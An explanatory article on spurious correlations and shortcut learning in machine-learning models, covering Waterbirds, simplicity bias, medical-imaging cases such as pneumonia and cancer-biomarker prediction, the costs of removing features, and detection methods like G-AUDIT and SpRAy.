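# Making AI models safer by removing spurious correlations: what current methods get wrong and what new ones need

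## What a spurious correlation is and why models learn it

In statistics, a spurious correlation is an association between two variables that comes from coincidence or a common cause, not from an effect of one on the other. In machine learning, the term covers a more practical problem. A model learns from examples, each of which pairs an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, with a label that gives the right answer. The model can use any property of the input that correlates with the label in those examples, even one that has little to do with the task. If that correlation no longer holds once the model is in use, the model fails, often with no sign of the problem in its earlier test scores. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases from image recognition, medicine and language processing, including classifiers that recognise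 cows by the grass around them, and argues that these are symptoms of one underlying problem.

Much of the research uses a single test case, a dataset called Waterbirds, in which a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training data, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 5% on land, and did the reverse for landbirds.

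The bird's appearance is the core feature because it determines the right answer even when conditions change. The background is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but may not do so in use. A model that relies on the background has learned a shortcut. The shortcut can cause errors under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. For example, the model could mislabel ducks photographed walking on the grass in a city park.

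*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) formally defines a spurious feature as one that provides information about the label beyond what the core feature provides during training, but no such extra information in deployment. On this definition, the background matters in training only when the bird leaves some doubt about the label, for example because it is small or half hidden.

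### A thousand birds

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 images in four groups, where a group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. A group label is an annotation that records which group an example belongs to. One hypothetical model uses only the background and predicts "waterbird" whenever it detects water. Another uses only the bird and is right nine times out of ten, whatever the background.

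| | Images | Correct, background only | Correct, bird only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 490 | 490 | 441 |
| Waterbirds on land | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Landbirds on water | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Landbirds on land | 490 | 490 | 441 |
| **Average accuracy** | | 98% | 90% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | 0% | 90% |
| **Average-group accuracy** | | 50% | 90% |

Average accuracy counts every image equally. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, and average-group accuracy is the mean of the four group scores. The background model scores eight points higher on average accuracy but much lower on the other two measures. It scores 98% only because 98% of the birds in the data are where one would expect them. If half the birds were where one would expect them, it would score 50%, and if only 2% were, it would score 2%.

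Developers normally check a model on a validation set, which is data they hold back from training. If they pick 200 of these images at random, they will get roughly 98, 2, 2 and 98 from the four groups, and the background model will again score 98%. Anyone who chooses between the two models by validation accuracy will choose the wrong one. A larger validation set with the same proportions will estimate the same accuracies more precisely, so it will lead to the same choice. Measuring accuracy separately for each group helps, but in a group of two images it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

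For this reason Sagawa and colleagues gave each kind of bird equal numbers of land and water backgrounds in the validation and test sets, which they could do only because they made the images themselves. They warned that a typical validation set would be skewed like the training set. When they report average accuracy, they weight the groups by their share of the training data, so their "average" corresponds to the 98% in the table, not the 50%. Other papers may define the average differently, and the two figures can be very far apart.

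Geirhos and colleagues make the same point with a toy dataset of stars and moons. At least three rules sort the images correctly: the shape of the object, its position, and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). Testing a model on images from the same source can't show which of these rules it uses. They trained a simple network on the data, and its performance fell to chance when they moved the objects, because it had learned position.

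The problem also occurs outside images and in data without clear groups. Tanaka and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a given mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale unevenly while preserving that order does not change their behaviour and should not change the prediction. The model reached an R² of 0.85 on ordinary test problems (1 would be perfect prediction) but only 0.23 on stretched versions of them. A second model, restricted to features that stretching cannot alter, did worse than the first on the ordinary problems but better on the stretched ones, where it reached 0.45.

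### Why ordinary training favours the shortcut

Ordinary training has the technical name empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It looks for the model settings θ that make the average error over all n training examples as small as possible:

minimise (1/n) × Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer for input xᵢ moves away from the label yᵢ. The formula does not refer to groups. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) notes that because the procedure ignores the spurious attribute, it will rely on that attribute wherever it is strongly tied to the label and easier to learn. In the example of the thousand birds, each large group has a weight of 0.49 in the average and each small group a weight of 0.01, so cutting the error by one point on waterbirds on water lowers the average as much as cutting it by 49 points on waterbirds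 on land.

That cannot be the whole explanation, though. A model that recognised the birds perfectly would score 100% and beat the background model even on average error, which is what ERM minimises. We still need to explain why training so often fails to produce a model that relies on the core feature.

Models learn spurious correlations partly because a large network can reach zero training error without learning the core feature properly. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds until it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On new images it scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, offers memorisation as the explanation, since a big enough network can store the few examples that break the pattern and use the shortcut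 for everything else. There was a similar gap on real photographs, where a model that judged whether celebrities had blond hair scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group. Blond men made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images in that dataset.

The other reason models learn spurious correlations is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simpler of two predictive features. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed how strong this bias can be. Each image in one experiment had a handwritten digit in one half and a vehicle in the other. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to predict the label. Four standard image networks all used only the digit. Swapping the vehicles at random had no effect on their answers, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.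 The vehicles were still learnable, since one of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy on the vehicles alone.

In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues built artificial data in which a simple feature gave the right answer 95% of the time and several complex features gave it every time. Networks that saw only the complex features reached 100% accuracy. Networks that saw everything used only the simple feature and stopped at about 95%, and adjusting the usual training settings did not change this. The shortcut therefore lowered accuracy even without any distribution shift. However, the data were designed to separate simple from complex features as sharply as possible, and networks trained on natural images usually use a mix of both, which is consistent with the intermediate result of 60% on Waterbirds.

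Researchers don't agree on what makes a feature "simple". Shah and colleagues count the straight pieces needed to draw the boundary between the classes, which is hard to do for photographs. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists half a dozen competing definitions and finds no consensus, although he expects them to agree in most practical cases. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, avoid the word and separate a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In one of their tests, each image showed a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape helped predict the label. The network relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels, even when its colour was the less reliable predictor. This may be why backgrounds cause so much trouble, since they usually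 take up more of a photograph than the object does.

The features a network learns first are not always the ones it relies on most at the end of training. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes image networks that learned colour first but ended up relying more on shape. Early in training on Waterbirds, though, networks do seem to rely on whatever they learn first. After one pass through the data, the network of Sagawa and colleagues had 93.8% average accuracy but only 6.7% on the worst group. Some of that gap is probably due to another imbalance. If 56 images are 5% of the waterbirds, then waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the training set, and a network can do well early on by answering "landbird" too often. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) likewise found that the large share of landbirds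 had become a shortcut in its own right.

The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total length, in bits, has two parts:

total = L + N × D

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule itself, N is the number of examples, and D is the number of extra bits needed per example because the rule predicts imperfectly. A rule about birds has a larger L and a smaller D than a background rule, so it gives the shorter total description once N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. Suppose a background rule is right 98% of the time, which requires about 0.14 more bits per image than a perfect bird rule, and the bird rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe. The bird rule then gives the shorter total only after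 about 14,000 images. If the background rule were right only 90% of the time, about 4,300 images would be enough. If every waterbird in the data were on water and every landbird on land, the difference in D would be zero, and no amount of data would make the bird rule's total shorter.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured handwritten digits, and the predicted switching points closely matched the observed ones (a correlation of 0.976). The networks switched gradually, however, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump. The experiments also gave a reason not to rely on data alone, because with still more examples the networks switched from the digit's shape to complicated watermarks that predicted the label even better in training but were no more trustworthy in use.

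Researchers disagree about whether simplicity bias is unavoidable. Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models but a clear bias once they added a single nonlinear layer, and they regard it as inevitable in nonlinear networks. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing only the activation function, the small nonlinear step inside each unit of the network, could steer a model towards either half of a two-part image. This did not completely prevent shortcut learning, so the two findings are compatible. Design choices can shift the preference, but some of it remains. Paren's experiments on synthetic data suggest that Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, have a stronger simplicity bias than plain multi-layer networks. His Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the comparison is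 only suggestive.

### Four meanings of "spurious"

So far a feature has counted as spurious if its link to the label may not hold when the model is used. Statisticians use the term differently. Waterbirds do spend their time on water, so the correlation would appear in any representative sample. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates links like this from those created by how the data was collected, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. It also points out that the task determines which features are relevant. The background would be relevant if the task were to classify birds by habitat.

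Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, went through 287 papers to see what researchers mean by the word. Only 12 of them, or 4%, relied on causation. The others judged a correlation by what it does, in one or more of four senses:

- Relevance (104 papers): the feature has nothing to do with the task.
- Generalisability (126 papers): the correlation does not hold on other data.
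- Human-likeness (53 papers): a person doing the same task would not use it.
- Harmfulness (80 papers): using it hurts or disadvantages someone.

The choice of meaning hardly matters for a bird on the wrong background, but it matters a good deal for software that detects abusive posts. Much online abuse is aimed at minorities, so words such as "gay" or "lesbian" are correlated with abuse, and Bell and Wang describe the link as true and stable. The correlation is therefore not spurious by the test of generalisability, but it is spurious by the test of harmfulness, because a filter that uses it will take down innocent posts by and about gay people. It is arguably also spurious by the tests of human-likeness and relevance. A moderator who reads the whole sentence would not condemn it for one word, and whom a post mentions is irrelevant if the task is to judge how the post treats people.

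The disagreement affects how developers test the filter. A developer who thinks only of generalisability will test it on fresh posts, find that the correlation still holds, and see nothing wrong. But the errors fall on harmless posts that mention a minority, and they show up only when someone measures accuracy on those posts separately.

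## Deciding whether a shortcut is a safety problem and should be removed

The abuse filter relies on a correlation that is stable and still does harm. Other shortcuts do little harm, so anyone who finds one has to decide whether it matters. The usual argument that fewer shortcuts make deployment safer has four steps:

1. A feature predicts the label in the training data, and the model learns to use it.
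2. The test data come from the same source, so the feature works there too and the model scores well.
3. In use, the link between the feature and the label weakens or breaks.
4. The model makes errors on the people or situations for which the link fails, and nothing warns those who rely on it.

Controlled experiments support the first two steps well. Good evidence also shows that correlations found at one hospital can fail at another, though it comes from stored images rather than systems in use. The evidence on who is harmed by the errors is thinner and often doesn't show whether a shortcut caused them.

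### Pneumonia at three hospitals

An early medical case comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, then tested it on X-rays from a third hospital network, in Indiana. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two original hospitals and 0.815 on those from Indiana.

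Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so the hospital predicted the label. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network recognised either hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

The drop in AUC from 0.931 to 0.815 exaggerates how much worse the network was at detecting pneumonia in Indiana, though. Its AUC was 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 among NIH patients alone. The 0.931 overstated how well it detected pneumonia, because the network could raise that score by ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. The main danger here is that doctors would trust the model too much.

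A second experiment gives better evidence that the shortcut itself did damage. Zech and colleagues drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. They changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in the data | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
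| 9% Mount Sinai, 1% NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% Mount Sinai, 0.1% NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the shortcut grew stronger, the network scored higher on data from the hospitals it was trained on and lower on data from other hospitals. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the confidence intervals for the network's scores there are wide and overlap. However, the same pattern appeared when NIH had most of the cases.

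Building a model for a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, the pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, and the two used portable scanners from different manufacturers. A network told the two departments' images apart every time. The researchers noticed the difference between the scanners only when they looked through the images by hand.

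Testing at other hospitals can also fail to reveal a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a tube on the X-ray is a sign of the condition almost anywhere. The patients who most need the diagnosis are those in the emergency department who don't have a tube yet, and Zech and colleagues point out that a model could miss them if it learned to look for the tube.

### Cancer biomarkers

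In a more recent study, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026, Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues examined models that predict a tumour's biomarkers, such as gene mutations that guide treatment, from microscope images of tissue. The study covered more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* (2026).

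Biomarkers often occur together. For example, mutations in the BRAF gene often accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. A model can therefore predict BRAF mutations by recognising MSI. To check for this, the researchers measured accuracy within groups of patients who shared the linked factor, such as those with MSI-positive tumours.

An example shows why this works. Suppose 100 tumours have MSI and 50 of them carry the BRAF mutation, while another 100 lack MSI and only 5 carry it. A model that detects only MSI has an AUC of 0.78 across all 200 tumours. Among the tumours with MSI, its AUC is 0.5 because it gives them all the same score.

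In the real data, accuracy within such groups fell substantially, though the University of Warwick does not give a figure. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) reports similar declines when the researchers grouped patients by tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks, or by the total number of mutations. For some biomarkers the models scored just over 80%, compared with about 75% for a prediction from tumour grade alone, so a hospital that already has the grade would gain about five points.

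The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* quotes the researchers' warning that a model with a high overall AUC may still confuse BRAF mutations with MSI. Because the two need different therapies, this error could lead to the wrong treatment. The researchers see a role for these models in screening and triage, but not as a replacement for molecular tests.

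A model's performance can fall within groups even when it isn't using a shortcut. If a mutation itself makes the tissue look more abnormal, grade is partly an effect of the mutation, and comparing only tumours of the same grade hides some of the real signal. The BRAF case is clearer because MSI is a separate biomarker with its own consequences for treatment.

### Traces of the camera

Some shortcuts are invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to use. Earlier work had found that these numbers reveal what kind of camera took a picture and how software processed it. *Invisible Shortcuts* attributes this to correlations in the training data. For example, among about 40 million captioned web images, football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than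 pictures of plots of land, so traces left by the lens can help predict the subject.

To test whether such correlations cause the sensitivity, the researchers recompressed ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They gave each class its own JPEG compression setting and varied how often its images received that setting. As the correlation grew stronger, accuracy rose on test images compressed in the same way. When it was strong, accuracy also fell on ordinary images. The network also became better at recognising the make of camera, which the researchers had not linked to the classes, so it had apparently learned to use faint pixel-level traces in general.

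The effect is much milder in natural data. The association between JPEG settings and classes in standard ImageNet was only 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, and weak artificial correlations caused no noticeable loss of accuracy on ordinary images. The experiments clearly show that networks learn this shortcut, but they give little reason to think it often causes serious errors.

### Who suffers from the errors

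In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of models on chest X-rays and measured how often each model missed disease in patients of different ages, races and sexes. The gaps in miss rates between age groups reached 30%. Models whose internal features contained more information about a patient's age also tended to have larger gaps, as one would expect if they used age as a shortcut.

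Such gaps can appear only when a model is used in a new place, so testing where it was trained can miss them. One model, trained on X-rays from Stanford, was about equally likely to call a sick man or a sick woman healthy there. On X-rays from Boston, the rate of this mistake rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. The two hospitals differ in many ways, so the comparison does not establish that a shortcut was responsible.

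*The Case for Local AI Development*, a paper on X-ray tools for former miners in southern Africa, adds that marginalised groups typically suffer the most harm when a tool is used on people unlike those in its training data.

### Correlations worth keeping

Developers need not remove every feature that is not a direct cause of the label. Breast cancer is more common in women, and melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) note that ignoring such facts may make a medical model worse, but warn that a model that gives them too much weight can miss breast cancer in a man. Yang and colleagues suggest that when a trait affects a disease, the model should rely on it as much as the true effect justifies.

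Whether a feature is useful also depends on the task. Stojnić and colleagues found that the networks most sensitive to JPEG traces were better at detecting AI-generated images, since detection depends on the same faint pixel patterns. If a company used the same encoder for object recognition and fake-image detection, removing this sensitivity to improve recognition might weaken detection.

### What removal can cost

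Removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when the core features contain everything needed to predict the label. Khani and Liang (2020) explain why in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, using a small mathematical example that is easier to follow as a shopping bill.

Suppose a model has to predict the price of a bag of fruit. Apples and pears cost £2 each. The model can use the number of fruit and the bag's weight, which does not affect the price. An apple weighs one unit. The training data contain a single bag, which holds one apple and costs £2.

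Many rules fit that one bag. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the rule with the smallest multipliers (strictly, the smallest sum of their squares), a tendency of the usual training procedure. The two models then learn:

- without the weight: price = 2 × apples + 0 × pears (sum of squares 4)
- with the weight: price = 1 × apples + 1 × weight (sum of squares 2)

Both rules are right about the training bag, but they differ on new ones.

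| New bag | True price | Without the weight | With the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pear, if pears weigh 2 units | £2 | £0 | £2 |
| One pear, if pears weigh 5 units | £2 | £0 | £5 |
| One apple and a 3-unit stone | £2 | £2 | £5 |

Neither model was trained on pears. The first therefore treats them as free, while the second gets some information about them from the weight. If a pear weighs between 0 and 4 units, removing the weight as an input makes predictions about pears worse. But keeping it is risky because, as with the stone, someone can change the weight without changing the price.

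In general, the effect of removing a feature depends on what the training data leave out and whether the feature is a good guide there. The correlation between the feature and the label is not enough to predict this effect. Khani and Liang prove that removal can raise the error even in a balanced dataset, where knowing the feature doesn't help predict the label. Their proof covers simple linear models with fewer examples than features, but they found similar effects in neural networks.

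In one experiment, a network judged from 1,000 labelled photographs whether celebrities were wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature.

| | Share of people | Accuracy with earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| **Everyone** | | **83.5%** | **82.5%** |

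Removing the feature lowered average accuracy by one point and raised worst-group accuracy by almost 26 points. For every 1,000 people, it added about 35 errors in the groups that fit the pattern and prevented about 25 in the groups that didn't. Someone would therefore remove the feature if they cared more about protecting the worst-off group than about minimizing total errors.

The choice is harder when removing a shortcut reduces one kind of error but increases another. Khani and Liang also replaced identity terms such as "gay" with a neutral token in a detector of toxic comments. Accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless comments containing "gay" but fell by 40 points on toxic ones, so the detector wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments but missed more abuse. Some of the lost accuracy may not be a real loss, because human raters had labelled comments such as "username is gay" as toxic.

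Removing one shortcut can also increase reliance on another. When the lipstick model could no longer use hair colour, its accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. Stojnić and colleagues saw the opposite with camera traces. Training an encoder to ignore JPEG compression also made it less sensitive to other kinds of processing. This is probably because the camera traces share the same pixel-level signal, while hair colour and earrings are separate clues that can replace each other.

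The accuracy lost by removing a feature can be reduced. Khani and Liang found that the gap between the models with and without the feature shrank as the training set grew. They also had the original model label another 50,000 photographs, then added these to the training data for a model without the earrings feature. That model reached 83.2% on average and 58.7% on people with earrings only, so it kept most of the benefit of removal while losing little accuracy.

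Removing a shortcut can even raise accuracy when conditions change. Stojnić and colleagues reduced an ordinary image network's sensitivity to camera traces by blurring its training images, altering their colours and turning some grey. Its accuracy on sketches of the same objects rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. When they instead adjusted encoders that were already trained, those that had been most sensitive improved the most, and some that had been less sensitive got worse.

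### Failures with other causes

A model may do badly on a group for reasons unrelated to a shortcut, and removing a feature does not fix these. Brown and colleagues list several such reasons: a disease may look different in some patients, the training data may include too few of them, or their images and labels may be of poorer quality.

They devised a test to separate shortcuts from other causes of unequal errors. They trained many versions of the same model, adding a second output that predicts the patient's age. By changing how this output influences training, they made some versions retain more information about age and others less. If a shortcut causes the unequal errors, the errors should be more unequal in versions that retain more information about age.

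For fluid around the lungs, age information had a weak but statistically significant correlation with unfairness (0.22). The correlation rose to 0.67 when the researchers strengthened the link between age and disease in the training data. It was not statistically significant for a skin model that detected acne less reliably in older patients. This model looked like an obvious case of an age shortcut, because it retained a lot of information about age and the acne patients in its training data were on average 18.6 years younger than the others.

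The acne result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because its correlation of 0.18 is not far below the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut for lung fluid. The test therefore doesn't rule out a small shortcut, but it suggests that making the model ignore age would not fix most of the problem.

Sometimes a model appears less accurate because of the test it is compared with. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* describes a model whose predictions of microsatellite instability (MSI) agreed less well with one laboratory test, possibly because that test and another standard test sometimes disagree about the same tumour. A developer who mistook the weaker agreement for a sign of a shortcut might remove a feature that was working properly.

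### Questions to answer before removing a feature

- Will the link hold wherever people use the model? A hospital's pneumonia rate says nothing about patients elsewhere, whereas the difference in breast cancer rates between men and women holds widely. If the model will stay in one place, someone still needs to check whether the link could change there, for example when the hospital buys a new scanner.
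- Does the model use the feature, or only retain information about it? Brown and colleagues found that models with similar amounts of information about age could have very different gaps in their errors. Being able to read a patient's age from a model's features is therefore not enough to show a harmful shortcut.
- Which errors will removal add, and which will it prevent? The developer needs error counts for each group and a view on how serious each error is. A missed tumour and an unnecessary follow-up scan should not count the same.
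- What will the model rely on instead? Testing only the removed feature will not detect a switch from hair colour to earrings.
- Would a less drastic measure work? A laboratory can confirm a predicted mutation with a molecular test before treatment, and a hospital can keep a model that looks for chest tubes out of its emergency department.

A good result at one hospital may not hold at another. Yang and colleagues found that several methods could close the error gaps between patient groups on data like the training data, with little loss of AUC. But in 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient trait, models that were fairer on such data tended to be less fair at other hospitals. For this reason, they question the long-term value of removing demographic shortcuts, although methods that removed demographic information from a model's internal features gave the smallest gaps at other hospitals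 on average.

None of these studies measured whether removing a shortcut led to fewer harms in real use. They scored models on existing data, so they can show fewer errors for a group of patients but not fewer delayed diagnoses or wrong treatments. Yang and colleagues caution that deploying a fair model does not guarantee equitable outcomes. To measure the effect on harms, a hospital would have to follow and compare patients whose doctors used the original model and patients whose doctors used the corrected one.

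## Finding the features a model wrongly relies on

To ask any of these questions, someone must already know which feature to ask about. Often nobody does, and people find the feature by luck, as happened with the two scanners at Mount Sinai. More systematic methods include auditing the training data, grouping a model's explanations of its answers, and having a language model propose patterns to test.

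These methods can show that a feature predicts the label in the data, that a trained model retains information about the feature, or that the model's answers depend on it. These are different findings, and many of the methods don't test for the last one.

### Auditing the data before training

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe a procedure called G-AUDIT, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed. It ranks the attributes recorded with each example, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph, by two scores:

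- Utility: how much the attribute reveals about the label.
- Detectability: how well a network can work out the attribute from the input alone.

An attribute is a risk only if both scores are high. The model receives the photograph but not the patient's record, so it can't use an attribute that leaves no trace in the photograph. An attribute that is unrelated to the label doesn't help the model predict it.

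Utility is the drop in uncertainty about the label Y once the attribute A is known:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H measures uncertainty in bits. Half of the thousand birds in the example are waterbirds, so H(Y) is 1. Knowing the background leaves about 0.14 bits of uncertainty, so the background's utility is about 0.86. G-AUDIT also adjusts the score for agreement expected by chance.

To measure detectability, the researchers divide the data into parts, train a network on all but one part to predict the attribute, and test it on the remaining part. They repeat this until every example has a prediction, then calculate how much the predictions reveal about the attribute's true values.

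The label can distort this measurement. If skin cancer is more common in older people, a network can guess a patient's age from the tumour, even if nothing else in the image reveals it. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which presents an earlier method with the same two scores, shows that this makes detectability hard to interpret when utility is high. G-AUDIT therefore trains separate networks on malignant and benign images. It doesn't separate the data by label when the input affects the label, as when doctors predict deaths from test results, because that would create false links. For example, if injury and disease both cause deaths, a patient who died without an injury is more likely to have had a disease.

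Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin photographs, with malignant or benign as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

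An image's size has nothing to do with cancer, but it can indicate which camera or clinic the image came from. The researchers had resized all images to the same dimensions, so the network must have detected the original size from other traces. An audit of age, sex and skin colour alone would have missed the three most suspicious attributes.

A two-valued attribute has a utility of about 0.05 if it matches an evenly split label 63% of the time. To estimate how much damage such a weak link could do, the researchers added an artificial mark that was easy to detect and about as closely linked to the label as the real attributes. When they trained a model on these images and tested it on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong answer, AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since a real attribute is harder to detect and its link to the label is more likely to weaken than to reverse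 completely.

The same method works on text and tables. In 5,201 passages from medical records, labelled for stigmatising language, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. This doesn't rule out unequal errors by race or sex, because all the obstetrics patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In records of intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes indicated that a value was missing, such as a temperature reading. Missing values can reflect a hospital's routines as well as the patient's condition.

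G-AUDIT can only rank attributes that someone has recorded, so it can't flag a ruler beside the mole if no one has noted which photographs show one. An attribute with a low utility score can also cause problems. Skin colour scored zero, but a model could still do worse on dark skin if it was trained on too few examples. And because the audit examines only the data, it can't show which attributes a particular model will use.

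### Information a model retains but may not use

Researchers often examine a trained model with a probe. They freeze the network, replace its last layer, and train the new layer to predict an attribute. If the probe succeeds, the network's internal features contain information about that attribute.

Drenkow and colleagues used a probe on a network that classified skin lesions. The probe recovered the patient's sex with an F1 score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Sex had almost no connection to the label in that dataset, so the network had retained information that could hardly have helped it classify the lesions.

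To show that a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the model's answer changes. The cleanest way is a counterfactual edit, a copy of an input that differs only in that feature.

### Clustering a model's explanations

In a well-known example of such a test, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both were good at recognising horses. The researchers made heatmaps of the pixels that contributed most to each answer. The heatmap for one classifier, a deep network, highlighted the horse and rider, while the heatmap for the other, an older type of model, highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

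When the researchers cut out the tag, the older model became much less confident that the picture showed a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse". Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues.

The heatmaps came from a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the model's output score and divides it among the units in the layer before, then repeats this until it reaches the pixels. Each unit j passes its relevance R back to the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions z:

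relevance passed from j to i = Rⱼ × zᵢⱼ / (sum of all contributions to j)

For example, if a unit has a relevance of 6 and two others contributed 2 and 1 to it, they receive 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same at every layer, so the pixels' relevances add up to the output score.

Nobody can study thousands of heatmaps one at a time. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups:

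1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest.
2. Measure how similar the heatmaps are and link each one to its nearest neighbours.
3. Use the pattern of links to describe each heatmap with a few numbers, so that closely linked heatmaps get similar descriptions.
4. Group the descriptions into clusters, then have a person look at the images in each cluster and work out what they have in common.

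SpRAy found that the older model used four cues to recognise a horse: a horse with a rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a tag on an upright picture, and a tag on a wide one. It also revealed a shortcut in the deep network that the researchers had missed when checking heatmaps by hand. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added to make the pictures square. This padding usually continued the blue of the sky, and changing it strongly affected the network's answers.

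*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy to larger datasets by plotting the short descriptions from step 3 on a two-dimensional map that a person can search for clusters.

Unlike G-AUDIT, SpRAy doesn't need recorded attributes, but it needs a trained model and a person who can interpret the clusters. It works best when the spurious feature occupies its own region of the image. A colour cast covers the same pixels as the tissue it tints, so a heatmap can't separate the two. Taking the relevance values from a deeper layer can help, although finding the right layer takes trial and error.

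*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy on nine small versions of five image datasets, with few exceptions to the shortcut. Four of these versions had the same group sizes as the thousand birds.

SpRAy was almost perfect on artificial images whose spurious feature was background brightness. It produced no usable groups for four of the nine versions, including both with blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Its result was between these extremes on a version where the task was to recognise smiles and smiling faces usually had a bolder watermark. Ten images showed an unsmiling face with a bold watermark. SpRAy put 30 images in this group, but only six belonged there. Such mistakes carry over to any correction method that needs group labels.

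Even the successes took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender tried many settings and drew the boundaries by hand. They knew which feature they were looking for and doubt that someone who didn't could get the same results.

Some of the failures may have revealed new shortcuts, though. In the blond-hair images, the clusters often matched the background colour. In tissue images from two hospitals, they contained pictures with a black bar across them, all of which showed healthy tissue. The models may have used these features. SpRAy therefore seems better at suggesting possible shortcuts than at identifying which images contain a particular one.

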